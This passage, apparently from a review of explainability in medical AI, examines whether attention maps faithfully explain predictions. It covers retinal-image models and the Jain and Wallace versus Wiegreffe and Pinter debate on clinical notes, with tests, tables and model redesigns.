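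They also tested the effect of age by comparing people who later had heart attacks, whose average age was 72.1, with control groups of different ages. When the controls were 5.3 years younger on average, a model that used only each person's age had an AUC of 0.63, better than two of the transformers. RETFound's performance stayed stable as the age gap shrank, which suggests that it used more than age. A heat map could not have shown this, because the optic nerve and the vessels change with both age and disease, and the same region would be bright whichever one the network had detected.

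In *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026) adapted RETFound to predict age, using 71,343 Biobank participants. The average error was 2.85 years when the predictions for each person's photographs were averaged, and 2.99 years otherwise. Both errors are somewhat lower than the 3.26 years of Poplin and colleagues, though Trofimova and colleagues first excluded the worst quarter of the photographs.

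Unlike Poplin and colleagues, the researchers drew their maps from the network that made the predictions. The RELPROP maps were brightest at the macula and on one side of the optic disc. The attention maps, which combined the weights from all 24 layers, highlighted the same side of the disc and the area around the macula, but not the macula itself. They also highlighted the large vessels, especially in older women. The researchers trained five versions of the network on different subsets of the participants, and the attention maps varied more between versions than the RELPROP maps did.

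Trofimova and colleagues suggest that the network may attend to some regions for context while relying on others for the prediction. A simpler explanation may be that the attention maps and the predicted age come from different parts of the network. The maps show the weights of the class token, an extra position that belongs to no patch and collects information from all of them. But the predicted age seems to come from the average of the patches, without the class token, since the researchers adapted RELPROP to start from the patches alone. If so, the class token could affect the predicted age only through what the patches take from it in later layers, and its weights in the last layer could not affect the prediction.

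The researchers call attention maps "associative rather than causal", but in their abstract they cite the model's attention, along with genetic results, as evidence that the vessels play a greater part in women's retinal aging. The genetic evidence is independent of the maps and looks more convincing.

*Optimizing deep learning models for glaucoma screening with vision transformers* argues that a transformer's attention maps are more reliable than class activation maps because they come from a mechanism inside the model. Attention weights are part of the model's computation, as are millions of other numbers, but that doesn't make any of them a good summary of it.

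In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Ofosu Mensah and Berens (2025) object that attention isn't specific to a diagnosis. IMLE-Net's lead weights had the same limitation. Their network replaces the usual output layer with one that gives every location a score for each grade of eye disease. It then averages each grade's scores over the photograph and converts the averages into probabilities. Like RETAIN's contributions, the scores can be positive or negative and account for the whole output, although self-attention has already mixed information from neighboring locations.

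They tested the maps by removing the highest-ranked patches and measuring how much the network's confidence fell. For diabetic eye damage, a version of their network that favored small highlighted areas did best and a standard vision transformer did worst. But the standard transformer's maps came from Grad-CAM, so the test did not evaluate its attention weights. The new network was also more accurate than the standard transformer (85.3 versus 81.1 percent), so in this case the clearer explanation did not reduce accuracy.

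### Covering the vessels

Heat maps for heart risk often highlight so much of the retina that they do little to identify which parts matter to the prediction. *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images* describes a network that predicted major cardiac events within ten years with an AUC of 0.691. Its Grad-CAM maps indicated that the optic disc, the macula and the vessels mattered most, but these are the main structures in any retinal photograph. Covering one structure at a time shows more specifically which ones affect the prediction.

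Wang and colleagues covered regions of retinal images to test their predictions of kidney problems. Covering the vessels lowered the AUC from 0.665 to 0.610, the largest fall for any region, while covering the optic disc had almost no effect. Yet the disc was the region that stood out on the heat maps of the network they had chosen for that analysis. If the covering test used the same network, as seems likely, the maps highlighted a region that the network barely needed. The network may have used the same information from other regions, or the maps may have been wrong.

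Wang and colleagues conclude that the vessels are the primary source of predictive information, but the evidence is weak. The kidney test had 655 photographs, about 143 of them from patients with kidney problems, and the paper gives no margin of error for the fall in AUC. The starting AUC of 0.665 is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where the best network reached only 0.629. A mask that follows the vessels may leave their outline visible, so a network could still detect their shape.

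*Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* tried the opposite, making the vessels stand out. Plus disease is a sign of severe eye disease in premature babies. Doctors define it by widened, twisted vessels, so the relevant anatomy is known. The Grad-CAM maps overlapped the large vessels in selected examples. But when the researchers colored the vessels green and dimmed everything else, the AUC was 0.906, compared with 0.959 for the original photographs. They note that technical factors could explain the lower score, so it doesn't show that the vessels are unimportant. It does show that knowing the relevant anatomy may not be enough to identify everything the network needs.

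Some of that evidence may have no location. Trofimova and colleagues found that their age predictions were associated with a gene for eye pigmentation, which suggests that the overall color of the retina influenced the network. *Foundation model-based haemoglobin concentration estimation and anaemia risk assessment* tested for an effect of color by changing the brightness and saturation of the arteries alone, then of the whole photograph, and recording how the predicted hemoglobin level changed. A heat map can't replace this test, because an artery stays in the same place when its color changes.

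## The 2019 case against attention as explanation

Most of the clinical papers checked their attention maps against anatomy or medical knowledge, which can show only that a map is plausible. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with the model's own behavior. They worked with text, where it is easy to delete a word or move its weight to another word and see whether the output changes.

One of Jain and Wallace's models gave a movie review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The attention map highlighted the word "waste", which seems a good reason to call a review negative. Jain and Wallace then found different attention weights for the same review that highlighted "was" instead and left the output at 0.01. Someone who saw only the second map could conclude that "was" had made the review negative.

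Jain and Wallace ran their tests on ten text datasets, including two sets of MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Their main model had a bidirectional recurrent encoder, and they compared it with an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately before the attention layer combines the words. The recurrent models did the clinical tasks well enough for their predictions to be worth explaining, with F1 scores of 0.79 for diabetes and 0.92 for the type of anemia.

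For attention weights to count as an explanation, Jain and Wallace required that they agree with other measures of importance and that very different weights produce a different prediction. One of their three tests checked for agreement, and the other two changed the weights to see whether the prediction changed.

### Agreement with other importance measures

For each document, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient importance and by leave-one-out importance. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ:

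τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of words, C is the number of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ near 0. If τ is 0.47, the two rankings put about 74 percent of the pairs in the same order.

The table shows the average τ between attention and the other measures for the discharge summaries.

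| Summaries | Gradients, recurrent encoder | Gradients, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, negative | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Diabetes, positive | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Anemia, acute | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Anemia, chronic | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

The correlation was statistically significant for every discharge summary, but this is little evidence that it was strong, because even a weak correlation is significant in a text of nearly 2,000 words. The clinical correlations were also among the stronger ones. For posts about baseball and hockey, the average τ between attention and gradients was only 0.08 for one sport and 0.13 for the other.

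The averaging encoder did much better, partly because a word's attention weight directly scales its gradient. When the attention weights are fixed, the gradient is the word's own weight, times a quantity that depends only on that word, times a factor shared by the whole document. In a recurrent encoder, changing one word also changes the hidden states at other positions, so its gradient depends on many attention weights. This contrast fits Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the main problem was the mixing of words in the hidden states. By the same reasoning, RETAIN should do better than an ordinary recurrent model because each of its embeddings comes from a single visit, but Jain and Wallace didn't test it.

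Jain and Wallace acknowledge that any threshold for how high the correlation should be is subjective. They point out, however, that gradient and leave-one-out importance generally correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

A more serious problem is that Kendall's τ gives every pair of words the same influence. A summary of 1,858 words has about 1.7 million pairs, and only 9,275 of them include one of the five most heavily weighted words. Switching all of those pairs from right to wrong would lower τ by only about 0.01. Yet a doctor may notice only those five words on the map. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the standard τ a poor choice when the top of a ranking matters most, and uses a version that gives the top more influence.

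Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise, and that agreement could be strong for the top words alone. They argue that this noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance, as well as the correlations for the averaging encoder. I don't think the averaging encoder supports their argument, because it ties importance to attention for every word, including the least important, so the bottom of its ranking isn't just noise.

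Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues repeated the comparison for the same two clinical tasks in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020), using Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores and so depends heavily on the few largest. The correlation between attention and gradients was 0.65 for diabetes and 0.63 for anemia. These figures are not on the same scale as τ, but they suggest that attention and gradients agree better about the words with the highest scores than about the rest. The correlations were lower, at 0.55 and 0.43, with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

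Poor agreement also doesn't show which measure is wrong, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes later work that found little correlation among a range of importance measures and rejected agreement as a test, because comparing measures this way requires one of them to be nearly ideal.

Ali (2026) made such a comparison in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, using a network with attention between genes that was trained to recognize attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from the blood samples of 76 people. The attention ranking of the genes was negatively correlated with two other rankings, one from SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, and one from the fall in AUC after shuffling a gene's values between people. These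 correlations look worse than anything in the discharge summaries, but they are hard to interpret because the network's performance was not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.327). When a model's AUC is close to chance, small falls in it are mostly noise, and so is a ranking based on them.

### Shuffling the weights

In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept a document's hidden states fixed and randomly reassigned its attention weights to different words. They did this 100 times per document and recorded the median change in the output. For a yes-or-no task, the change in output is the change in the predicted probability.

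If a map highlights one word because the prediction depends on it, moving that word's weight elsewhere should change the prediction. In many documents the prediction hardly changed, even when a single word had a large share of the attention. For the movie review with "waste", the median change was 0.006.

Mohankumar and colleagues offer an explanation based on how similar in direction the hidden states in a document are. They measured this as the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states, where 1 means all the states have the same direction. The average was 0.61 for the diabetes summaries and 0.46 for the anemia ones, compared with 0.02 for random vectors in the same space.

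When the hidden states are similar, the attention weights have little effect on the prediction. Suppose the output layer assigns three hidden states the values 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Any attention weights will give a weighted average between 0.9 and 1.1, and so a probability between 0.71 and 0.75. The map could put nearly all the weight on any of the three words and the probability would stay in that range. Hidden states can easily be this similar in a recurrent encoder, since each one may summarize much of the document.

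### Searching for different weights

Random shuffling finds only some of the weights that leave a prediction unchanged. In their third test, Jain and Wallace searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. (They allowed 0.05 for question answering, which has many more possible answers.)

They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and α′, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

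JSD = ½ KL(α, m) + ½ KL(α′, m)

Here m is the average of the two sets, and KL(α, m) is the sum of αₜ ln(αₜ/mₜ) over all the words. The divergence is 0 when the two sets are identical and reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when no word has weight in both.

For many documents, the search found weights close to this maximum. Very different alternatives were slightly harder to find when one word had a large weight, but every collection had documents with both a large weight on one word and a very different alternative. Jain and Wallace conclude that an attention map of such a document is misleading if it implies that one word was mainly responsible for the output.

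The limit of 0.01 is less strict for confident predictions. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a total of about −4.6 before the conversion to a probability, and any total below −3.9 gives a probability within 0.01 of it. The alternative weights for the movie review could therefore have made the total far more negative and stayed within the limit. At a probability of 0.50, the total can change by only about 0.04 in either direction.

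Jain and Wallace also concede that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights they found. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made this a central objection in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation test but not the two tests that replace the weights. Jain and Wallace further concede that the alternative weights may highlight other valid reasons for the same prediction. They think a model should then highlight all the reasons, but accept that others may be satisfied with one sufficient reason.

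### Why alternatives exist

The existence of alternative weights follows from the arithmetic of a weighted sum. Suppose the output layer assigns three words the scores 2, 1 and 0. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give

0.5 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1

and the weights (0, 1, 0) give

0 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

Both maps give the same total and the same predicted probability of 0.73. But the first map highlights the first and third words, while the second highlights only the middle word, and the divergence between them is 0.69, the maximum possible.

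A softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, but that makes little difference, because any weights of the form (a, 1 − 2a, a) with a between 0 and 0.5 also give a total of 1. Two examples are (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01).

Longer inputs leave the weights much more freedom to change. The weights have to satisfy two equations, one making them sum to 1 and the other keeping the total the same. This leaves one direction in which the weights can change for a three-word input, and 1,856 directions for an average diabetes summary of 1,858 words.

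Different attention weights can produce the same summary vector, not just the same prediction. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved this for self-attention in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. If the vectors that the weights multiply have d independent numbers, keeping the weighted sum fixed imposes d equations, and making the weights sum to one adds another. An input with more than d + 1 positions therefore generally has infinitely many valid sets of weights that produce the same sum. For a summary vector of 256 numbers and a text of 1,858 words, the weights can change in at least 1,601 independent directions without changing the sum.

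Brunner and colleagues also separated each set of weights into a part that affects the sum, which they call "effective attention", and a part that cancels out. In BERT, whose attention layers use vectors of 64 numbers, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them fell as texts grew longer. The large weights on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared from effective attention, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that these tokens contribute little.

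Effective attention can be negative, so its values are not attention weights in the usual sense. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) confirms that attention weights are not unique for long inputs and proposes a different correction, which makes them unique while keeping them non-negative and summing to one.

The proof guarantees that other weights exist, but not that they are very different. If the original weights put almost everything on one word, there may be little room to change them. There is also less room when a model has few inputs. IMLE-Net, the model from the section on electrocardiograms, combines only twelve lead vectors. Keeping its five diagnostic outputs the same would leave six directions in which the lead weights could change, and keeping the whole summary vector the same would probably leave none.

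This makes the second requirement very demanding for long texts, since almost any weighted sum would fail it. Many different weightings of the exams could also have produced a student's final grade, but the weighting the teacher used still helped determine it. The tests do, however, refute the stronger claim, which readers easily take from an attention map, that the model would have made a different prediction if the weight had been on other words.

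### The diabetes exception

Attention behaved as Jain and Wallace had hoped in one clinical case, summaries that were positive for diabetes. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search for alternative weights found only fairly similar ones. For negative summaries, the search again found very different weights that gave the same output.

Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words indicate diabetes almost with certainty. This is plausible, because the task is to recognize a diagnosis that the summary may well mention by name. A simple example shows how such words could produce both results. Suppose one telling word has a score of 4 and every other word has a score of −2. With a weight of 0.9 on the telling word, the total is

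0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−2) = 3.4

and the predicted probability is 0.97. Shuffling almost always moves the large weight to another word, which brings the total close to −2 and the probability down to about 0.12. To keep the probability within 0.01 of its original value, any alternative must leave a weight between about 0.85 and 0.96 on the telling word.

In a summary without the telling word, every word has a score of −2. The total is −2 whatever the weights are, so neither shuffling them nor searching for others can change the prediction. The model classifies the summary as negative because the telling word is missing, and an attention map can't show this because it can only highlight words that are present.

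The exception doesn't appear in the rank correlations. The average τ between attention and gradients was lower for positive diabetes summaries (0.38) than for negative ones (0.47). A few predictive words have almost no influence on τ in such a long text, so the exception can exist without raising it.

Attention weights may therefore be fairly trustworthy when a prediction depends on a few unmistakable words. But doctors need an attention map least in such cases, because an ordinary text search would find the same words.

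### Clinical notes from two hospitals

In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the tests on predictions that hospitals might use, because predicting what will happen to a patient is harder than recognizing a diagnosis in a discharge summary. Using notes from MIMIC-III, their models predicted whether a patient would return within 30 days of leaving intensive care, whether the patient would die within a year, and which of 25 conditions the patient had. Using the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, they predicted whether complications would bring a patient back within 30 days of a hip or knee operation, with a separate model for each joint. Records averaged about 2,600 to 3,900 words, depending on the task.

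With recurrent encoders, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49. The lowest values were for the 25 conditions and for hip patients without complications, and the highest was for knee patients with complications. With averaging encoders, the range was 0.55 to 0.89.

For every type of encoder, shuffling the weights or searching for different ones left the prediction unchanged in a clear majority of cases. The averaging encoders therefore met the first requirement fairly well but failed the second, as we would expect from the arithmetic of long texts. In one patient's notes, which mention respiratory failure and a tracheostomy, very different weights changed the output only from 0.694 to 0.699.

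Attention did make the recurrent models much more accurate. The table compares the recurrent models' AUCs with those of logistic regression on a bag of words, which records the words in the notes but not their order. The last two columns show models that used weights from the logistic regression instead of learned attention.

| Task | Logistic regression | Recurrent, no attention | Recurrent, learned attention | Weights replaced after training | Weights replaced during training |
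|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hip complications | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 25 conditions | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Attention clearly improved the recurrent networks' predictions, raising their AUC by 0.08 to 0.13, but only to the level of logistic regression. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little here, especially for the knee operations, where the test set had just 48 patients with complications.

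This comparison may matter more to a hospital than the dispute about attention. Logistic regression gives each word a coefficient, and the coefficients of the words in a patient's notes show exactly how the model calculated its score. For these five tasks, a hospital could have had that explanation with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the coefficients wouldn't show what causes a complication. Newer language models may predict better than any of these networks.

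### Log-odds attention

The replacement weights in the last two columns come from a test that Jain and colleagues added in this study. A word's coefficient β in a logistic regression is the amount by which the word raises or lowers the log odds of the outcome. To compute the weights, they took the absolute value of each word's coefficient and applied a softmax over the document, so a word that lowers the predicted risk gets as much weight as one that raises it equally strongly. A word also gets the same score wherever it occurs, so the model can distinguish "failure" in "heart failure" from "failure" in "no sign of heart failure" only through the hidden states.

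Jain and colleagues first inserted these weights into networks trained with ordinary attention. The AUC fell by between 0.01 and 0.05 for four tasks and rose by 0.02 for knee complications. They describe the loss as insignificant for most tasks, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how well a model picks out the positive cases, fell from 0.47 to 0.41 for death within a year and from 0.58 to 0.48 for the 25 conditions. The learned weights evidently worked better than the replacements.

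Training the networks with log-odds weights from the start closed most of this gap. The AUC was within 0.03 of that for learned attention on every task, and the precision-recall area for the 25 conditions recovered to 0.56. Yet the log-odds weights often differed considerably from the learned ones.

These results suggest that long clinical notes contain many informative words, and that a network can predict about equally well from different selections of them. If so, a learned attention map shows one workable selection, and a doctor would be wrong to treat the words with low weights as irrelevant, since another network could make the same prediction mainly from those. The results don't show that any weights would work, because log-odds weights favor words known to be informative.

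### The reach of the results

Jain and Wallace tested only a few common forms of attention, mostly with recurrent encoders, and left out translation and other tasks that produce text. They thought carefully designed convolutional and other non-recurrent networks might do better. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that this early research dealt largely with classifiers, and tests text-generating language models by redirecting 16 to 24 percent of their attention.

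Other researchers reached similar conclusions by different methods. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed inputs to the attention layer and found that attention only "noisily predicts" the inputs' importance. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives formulas for several explanations of the same attention-based model and finds that explanations based on gradients or altered inputs are more informative than the attention weights.

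Medical researchers have taken up the criticism unevenly. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* says that clinical papers often confuse attention weights with importance scores. It cites Jain and Wallace and warns anesthesiologists not to assume that a heavily weighted moment in a brain-wave recording caused the predicted depth of anesthesia. The review then says that attention provides "genuine interpretability" for such recordings, because one model gave more weight to slow brain waves when it predicted deeper anesthesia, as neurophysiology would suggest. That match makes the explanation plausible, but the review doesn't say whether changing those weights would have changed the prediction.

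## Replies to the 2019 critique: fairer tests and redesigned models

Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that Jain and Wallace had tested attention unfairly by replacing weights in a way that no trained model would. They ran four tests of their own on the same diabetes and anemia summaries, along with movie reviews and other texts. Other researchers accepted that ordinary attention weights are hard to trust and redesigned the networks so that the weights would better explain predictions.

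### The case against swapping weights

Training adjusts the scoring function, encoder and output layer together, so each comes to depend on the others. Jain and Wallace broke this connection by choosing new attention weights for each document separately. For a diabetes summary of average length, they could choose 1,858 weights from scratch, whereas the model has to produce the weights for every summary from one set of learned parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that nobody had yet shown a model that would produce the alternative weights.

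This objection is fair, but changing the weights by hand still shows whether a single prediction depends on how they are distributed, even if the model would never produce the new weights itself. It can't show whether a model could learn to make all its predictions with very different attention maps.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an attention map can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one. For example, if a summary mentions both insulin and a high HbA1c, and either would be enough for the model to predict diabetes, then a map that highlights either one is correct. This argument shows that a map can be valid even when other maps are too, but it gives no reason to think that the word a map highlights is enough for the prediction.

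Very different attention maps can give the same prediction, and how much this matters depends on what people want from an explanation. If they want a plausible account, Wiegreffe and Pinter see no problem, though they say people would then have to judge the maps, which Jain and Wallace didn't ask anyone to do. The differences are a real problem for people who want to know how the model gets from its inputs to its output, so Wiegreffe and Pinter also looked for such maps, under stricter rules than Jain and Wallace had used.

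### Uniform weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether attention improved the models' predictions. They trained the same recurrent model with every attention weight fixed at the same value, so the output layer received a plain average of the hidden states. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia. On two collections of news texts, it fell by less than 0.01. They dropped those two collections, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

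The clinical tasks passed this check, but the model with uniform weights still achieved much of the learned-attention model's performance. A bidirectional encoder can spread information about a predictive word across many hidden states, so a plain average of those states still contains it.

They next trained eight models that differed only in the random numbers they started from, to see how much attention varies without anyone trying to change it. For negative diabetes summaries, the weights already differed a lot between these models. Jain and Wallace's very different weights for such summaries therefore look less remarkable. That helps Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument, but it's bad news for a doctor, since the map for a patient without diabetes may depend on a random draw. (Later studies retrained models on a larger scale to measure this.)

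### Borrowed weights for a word-level model

Another test takes the attention weights from the recurrent model and uses them in a simpler one that processes each word separately. The simpler model must use these weights in both training and testing. If the weights mark informative words, it should predict well.

| Weights in the word-level model | Diabetes F1 | Anemia F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 |
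| Learned by the word-level model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Borrowed from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Borrowed from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 |

Labeling every summary positive would give an F1 of about 0.33 for diabetes and 0.78 for anemia, so the word-level model with uniform weights was nearly useless for diabetes. The word-level model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it had learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the recurrent model's weights measure each word's importance in a way that is useful outside that model.

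The improvement may also have come from the weights encoding the recurrent model's prediction, since that model had processed the whole summary before setting them. For example, it could have put all its weight on the first word when it predicted diabetes and on the last word otherwise. If summaries usually begin and end with different words, the word-level model could then learn to tell the two cases apart, even though neither word has anything to do with diabetes. The real weights are probably less crude, but the test can't separate information about which words matter from information about the prediction.

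### A model trained to attend differently

For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. For each document, training minimized

TVD(ŷ₂, ŷ₁) − λ KL(α₂, α₁)

TVD is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, KL measures how far the second model's attention weights are from the original's, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the two sets of weights apart. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this training must find a single set of parameters that works for all the documents.

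The table shows some of the results for diabetes. The divergence is the one that Jain and Wallace used, with a maximum of 0.693.

| λ | F1 | Average change in probability | Average divergence of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| 0.0005 | 0.759 | 0.029 | 0.494 |
| 0.001 | 0.690 | 0.051 | 0.646 |
| 0.01 | 0.643 | 0.069 | 0.693 |

With λ at 0.0002, the second model matched the original's F1 of 0.775, but its attention diverged from the original's by 0.409. That is as much as if 59 percent of the weight in each summary had moved to words that had none before. For anemia, a model with a divergence of 0.481 had an F1 of 0.942, slightly above the original's 0.938. So whole models can learn alternative weights, as Jain and Wallace had suspected.

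Pushing the attention distributions further apart lowered the F1 score for diabetes. At the maximum divergence it was 0.643, lower than with uniform weights. Jain and Wallace, who searched separately for each document, had found larger differences in attention with smaller changes in the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the impression this gave "a considerable exaggeration", but they also say that most of their own curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

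The average of 0.409 may hide a difference between positive and negative summaries. About 80 percent of the test summaries are negative, so the average could be this high even if attention barely changed in the positive ones. When Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the classes separately, different attention changed the predictions most for the positive diabetes summaries. This agrees with the exception Jain and Wallace had found for these summaries.

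The attention weights that gave the word-level model an F1 of only 0.503 came from the model with λ at 0.001, which itself had an F1 of only 0.690. The result therefore shows that very different weights from a less accurate model worked poorly. It doesn't show how well the weights from the second model, which was as accurate as the original, would have worked.

For anemia, the altered weights were as good a guide as the original ones (0.932 and 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this partly to the large share of positive summaries and partly to a few indicative words that are hard to avoid, which kept the altered weights closer to the originals. The divergence was about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 for the other datasets, which is a small gap to explain such a different outcome.

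### Where the two sides agree

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results and confirmed that alternative weights exist for some tasks. They wrote that anyone who looks to attention for the one faithful explanation of a prediction should therefore be cautious. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* says the debate has neither proved nor disproved that attention is interpretable.

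Wiegreffe and Pinter added good evidence that learned attention weights aren't arbitrary, at least for diabetes. A researcher who wants to know which words in discharge summaries tend to go with a diagnosis could reasonably start from those weights. But a doctor who asks why the model gave a particular patient a high probability needs to know what the model would have predicted without the highlighted words, and none of the four tests removes words from a patient's record.

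### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg trace much of the dispute to unstated assumptions. They associate Jain and Wallace's tests with the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation is unfaithful if it changes while the input and output stay the same. They associate Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary with the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions.

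The assumption that equally accurate models work the same way is doubtful in medicine. The linear models that imitated a large medical-coding network had nearly the same AUC, although they computed their answers quite differently. Two models with different attention maps may both have faithful ones if they rely on different words. Training an equally accurate model with different attention therefore can't show that the original model's map is unfaithful.

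Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a third assumption that every heat map relies on, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Patient records often violate this assumption. A potassium reading may be alarming only because the patient takes a certain drug, and separate scores for the reading and the drug can't show that.

Because such assumptions rarely hold completely, Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. The diabetes results show why comparing inputs within a task is useful. Jain and Wallace's tests and Wiegreffe and Pinter's both suggest that attention is more informative about the prediction in positive summaries than in negative ones. A single score for the whole task would hide this difference, as would a yes-or-no verdict on whether attention is an explanation.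 A hospital that knew of it could show the attention map only when the model predicts diabetes.

A transformer has many sets of attention weights. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) presents a method that chooses, for each text, the combination that scores best on a measure of faithfulness. The paper concludes that attention can be an effective explanation of text classification when properly configured. But the chosen combination will tend to score high because it was selected for its score, so it needs checking with a measure that wasn't used to select it.

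Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against trusting a model because its designers call it inherently interpretable. They argue that this claim needs the same tests as any other explanation. Their warning applies to the redesigned networks.

### Hidden states that point in different directions

Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden states of a recurrent encoder are often so similar that it hardly matters which state gets the attention weight. They tried two ways of making the states less alike.

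One version changes the encoder itself. After computing a new hidden state h, it removes the part that points in the same direction as the sum m of all the earlier states:

h′ = h − ((h · m) / (m · m)) m

If m is (2, 0) and h is (3, 1), the subtraction removes (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1), which is at right angles to m. The other version, the Diversity LSTM, keeps the ordinary encoder (an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network) but adds a training penalty that grows with the similarity of the hidden states, which encourages them to differ.

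The table compares the Diversity LSTM with the ordinary one on the MIMIC-III summaries.

| | Diabetes, ordinary | Diabetes, diverse | Anemia, ordinary | Anemia, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 90.1% |
| Correlation of attention with gradients | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

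The penalty made the hidden states much less similar with almost no loss of accuracy. Changing the encoder worked less well for diabetes, where accuracy fell to 87.1 percent, not much above the 85.4 percent of a model that processes each word separately.

In the redesigned models, shuffling the attention weights changed the predictions much more than before, which was to be expected because training had pushed the hidden states apart. The larger change doesn't show that each state represents its own word. If every state held only a copy of the previous word, the states would differ as much as the words do and shuffling would change the output, but every highlight on the attention map would be one word too late. The correlations with gradients are better evidence, because Mohankumar and colleagues computed the gradients for the input words.

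They also trained another network to pick out a small set of words from which the model could still predict almost as accurately. For diabetes, the share of attention on these words rose from 74 to 83 percent, even though the set shrank from 46 to 35 percent of the text. For anemia, the share rose from 61 to 74 percent, but the set grew from 19 to 24 percent. The anemia model did not improve by this measure, since both versions gave these words a little over three times the attention they would get under equal weights.

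Fifteen computer science graduates compared the two models' attention maps on non-clinical text and clearly preferred the redesigned model's. They chose its maps for 72 percent of restaurant and business reviews, for example. On those reviews, the redesign had cut the share of attention on punctuation from 28.6 to 3.1 percent, which may explain much of their preference.

### Hidden states tied to their words

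Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, dealt with the mixing of words more directly. A classifier has no reason to preserve each word in the hidden state at its position, so they gave it one. They added a penalty on the squared distance between each hidden state hₜ and the embedding eₜ of its word, averaged over the T words:

(δ / T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

A larger δ keeps the hidden states closer to the words. This rules out the case in which every highlight is one word late.

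For anemia, the penalty lowered the F1 from 92.7 to 91.0 (out of 100) in models that score hidden states with a dot product. When Tutek and Šnajder replaced the trained attention weights with uniform ones, the ordinary model lost 10.2 points and the model trained with the penalty lost all 91.0. The difference was much smaller with Bahdanau and colleagues' scoring function, where the ordinary model lost 21.6 points and the penalized one lost 31.4.

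Tutek and Šnajder left the diabetes summaries out of this comparison because every change to the weights reduced the F1 score to zero. Wiegreffe and Pinter's model had an F1 of 0.706 with uniform weights, but it had used them throughout training and could adapt to them. Replacing the weights after training spreads the attention from a few telling words across a text of nearly 2,000 words.

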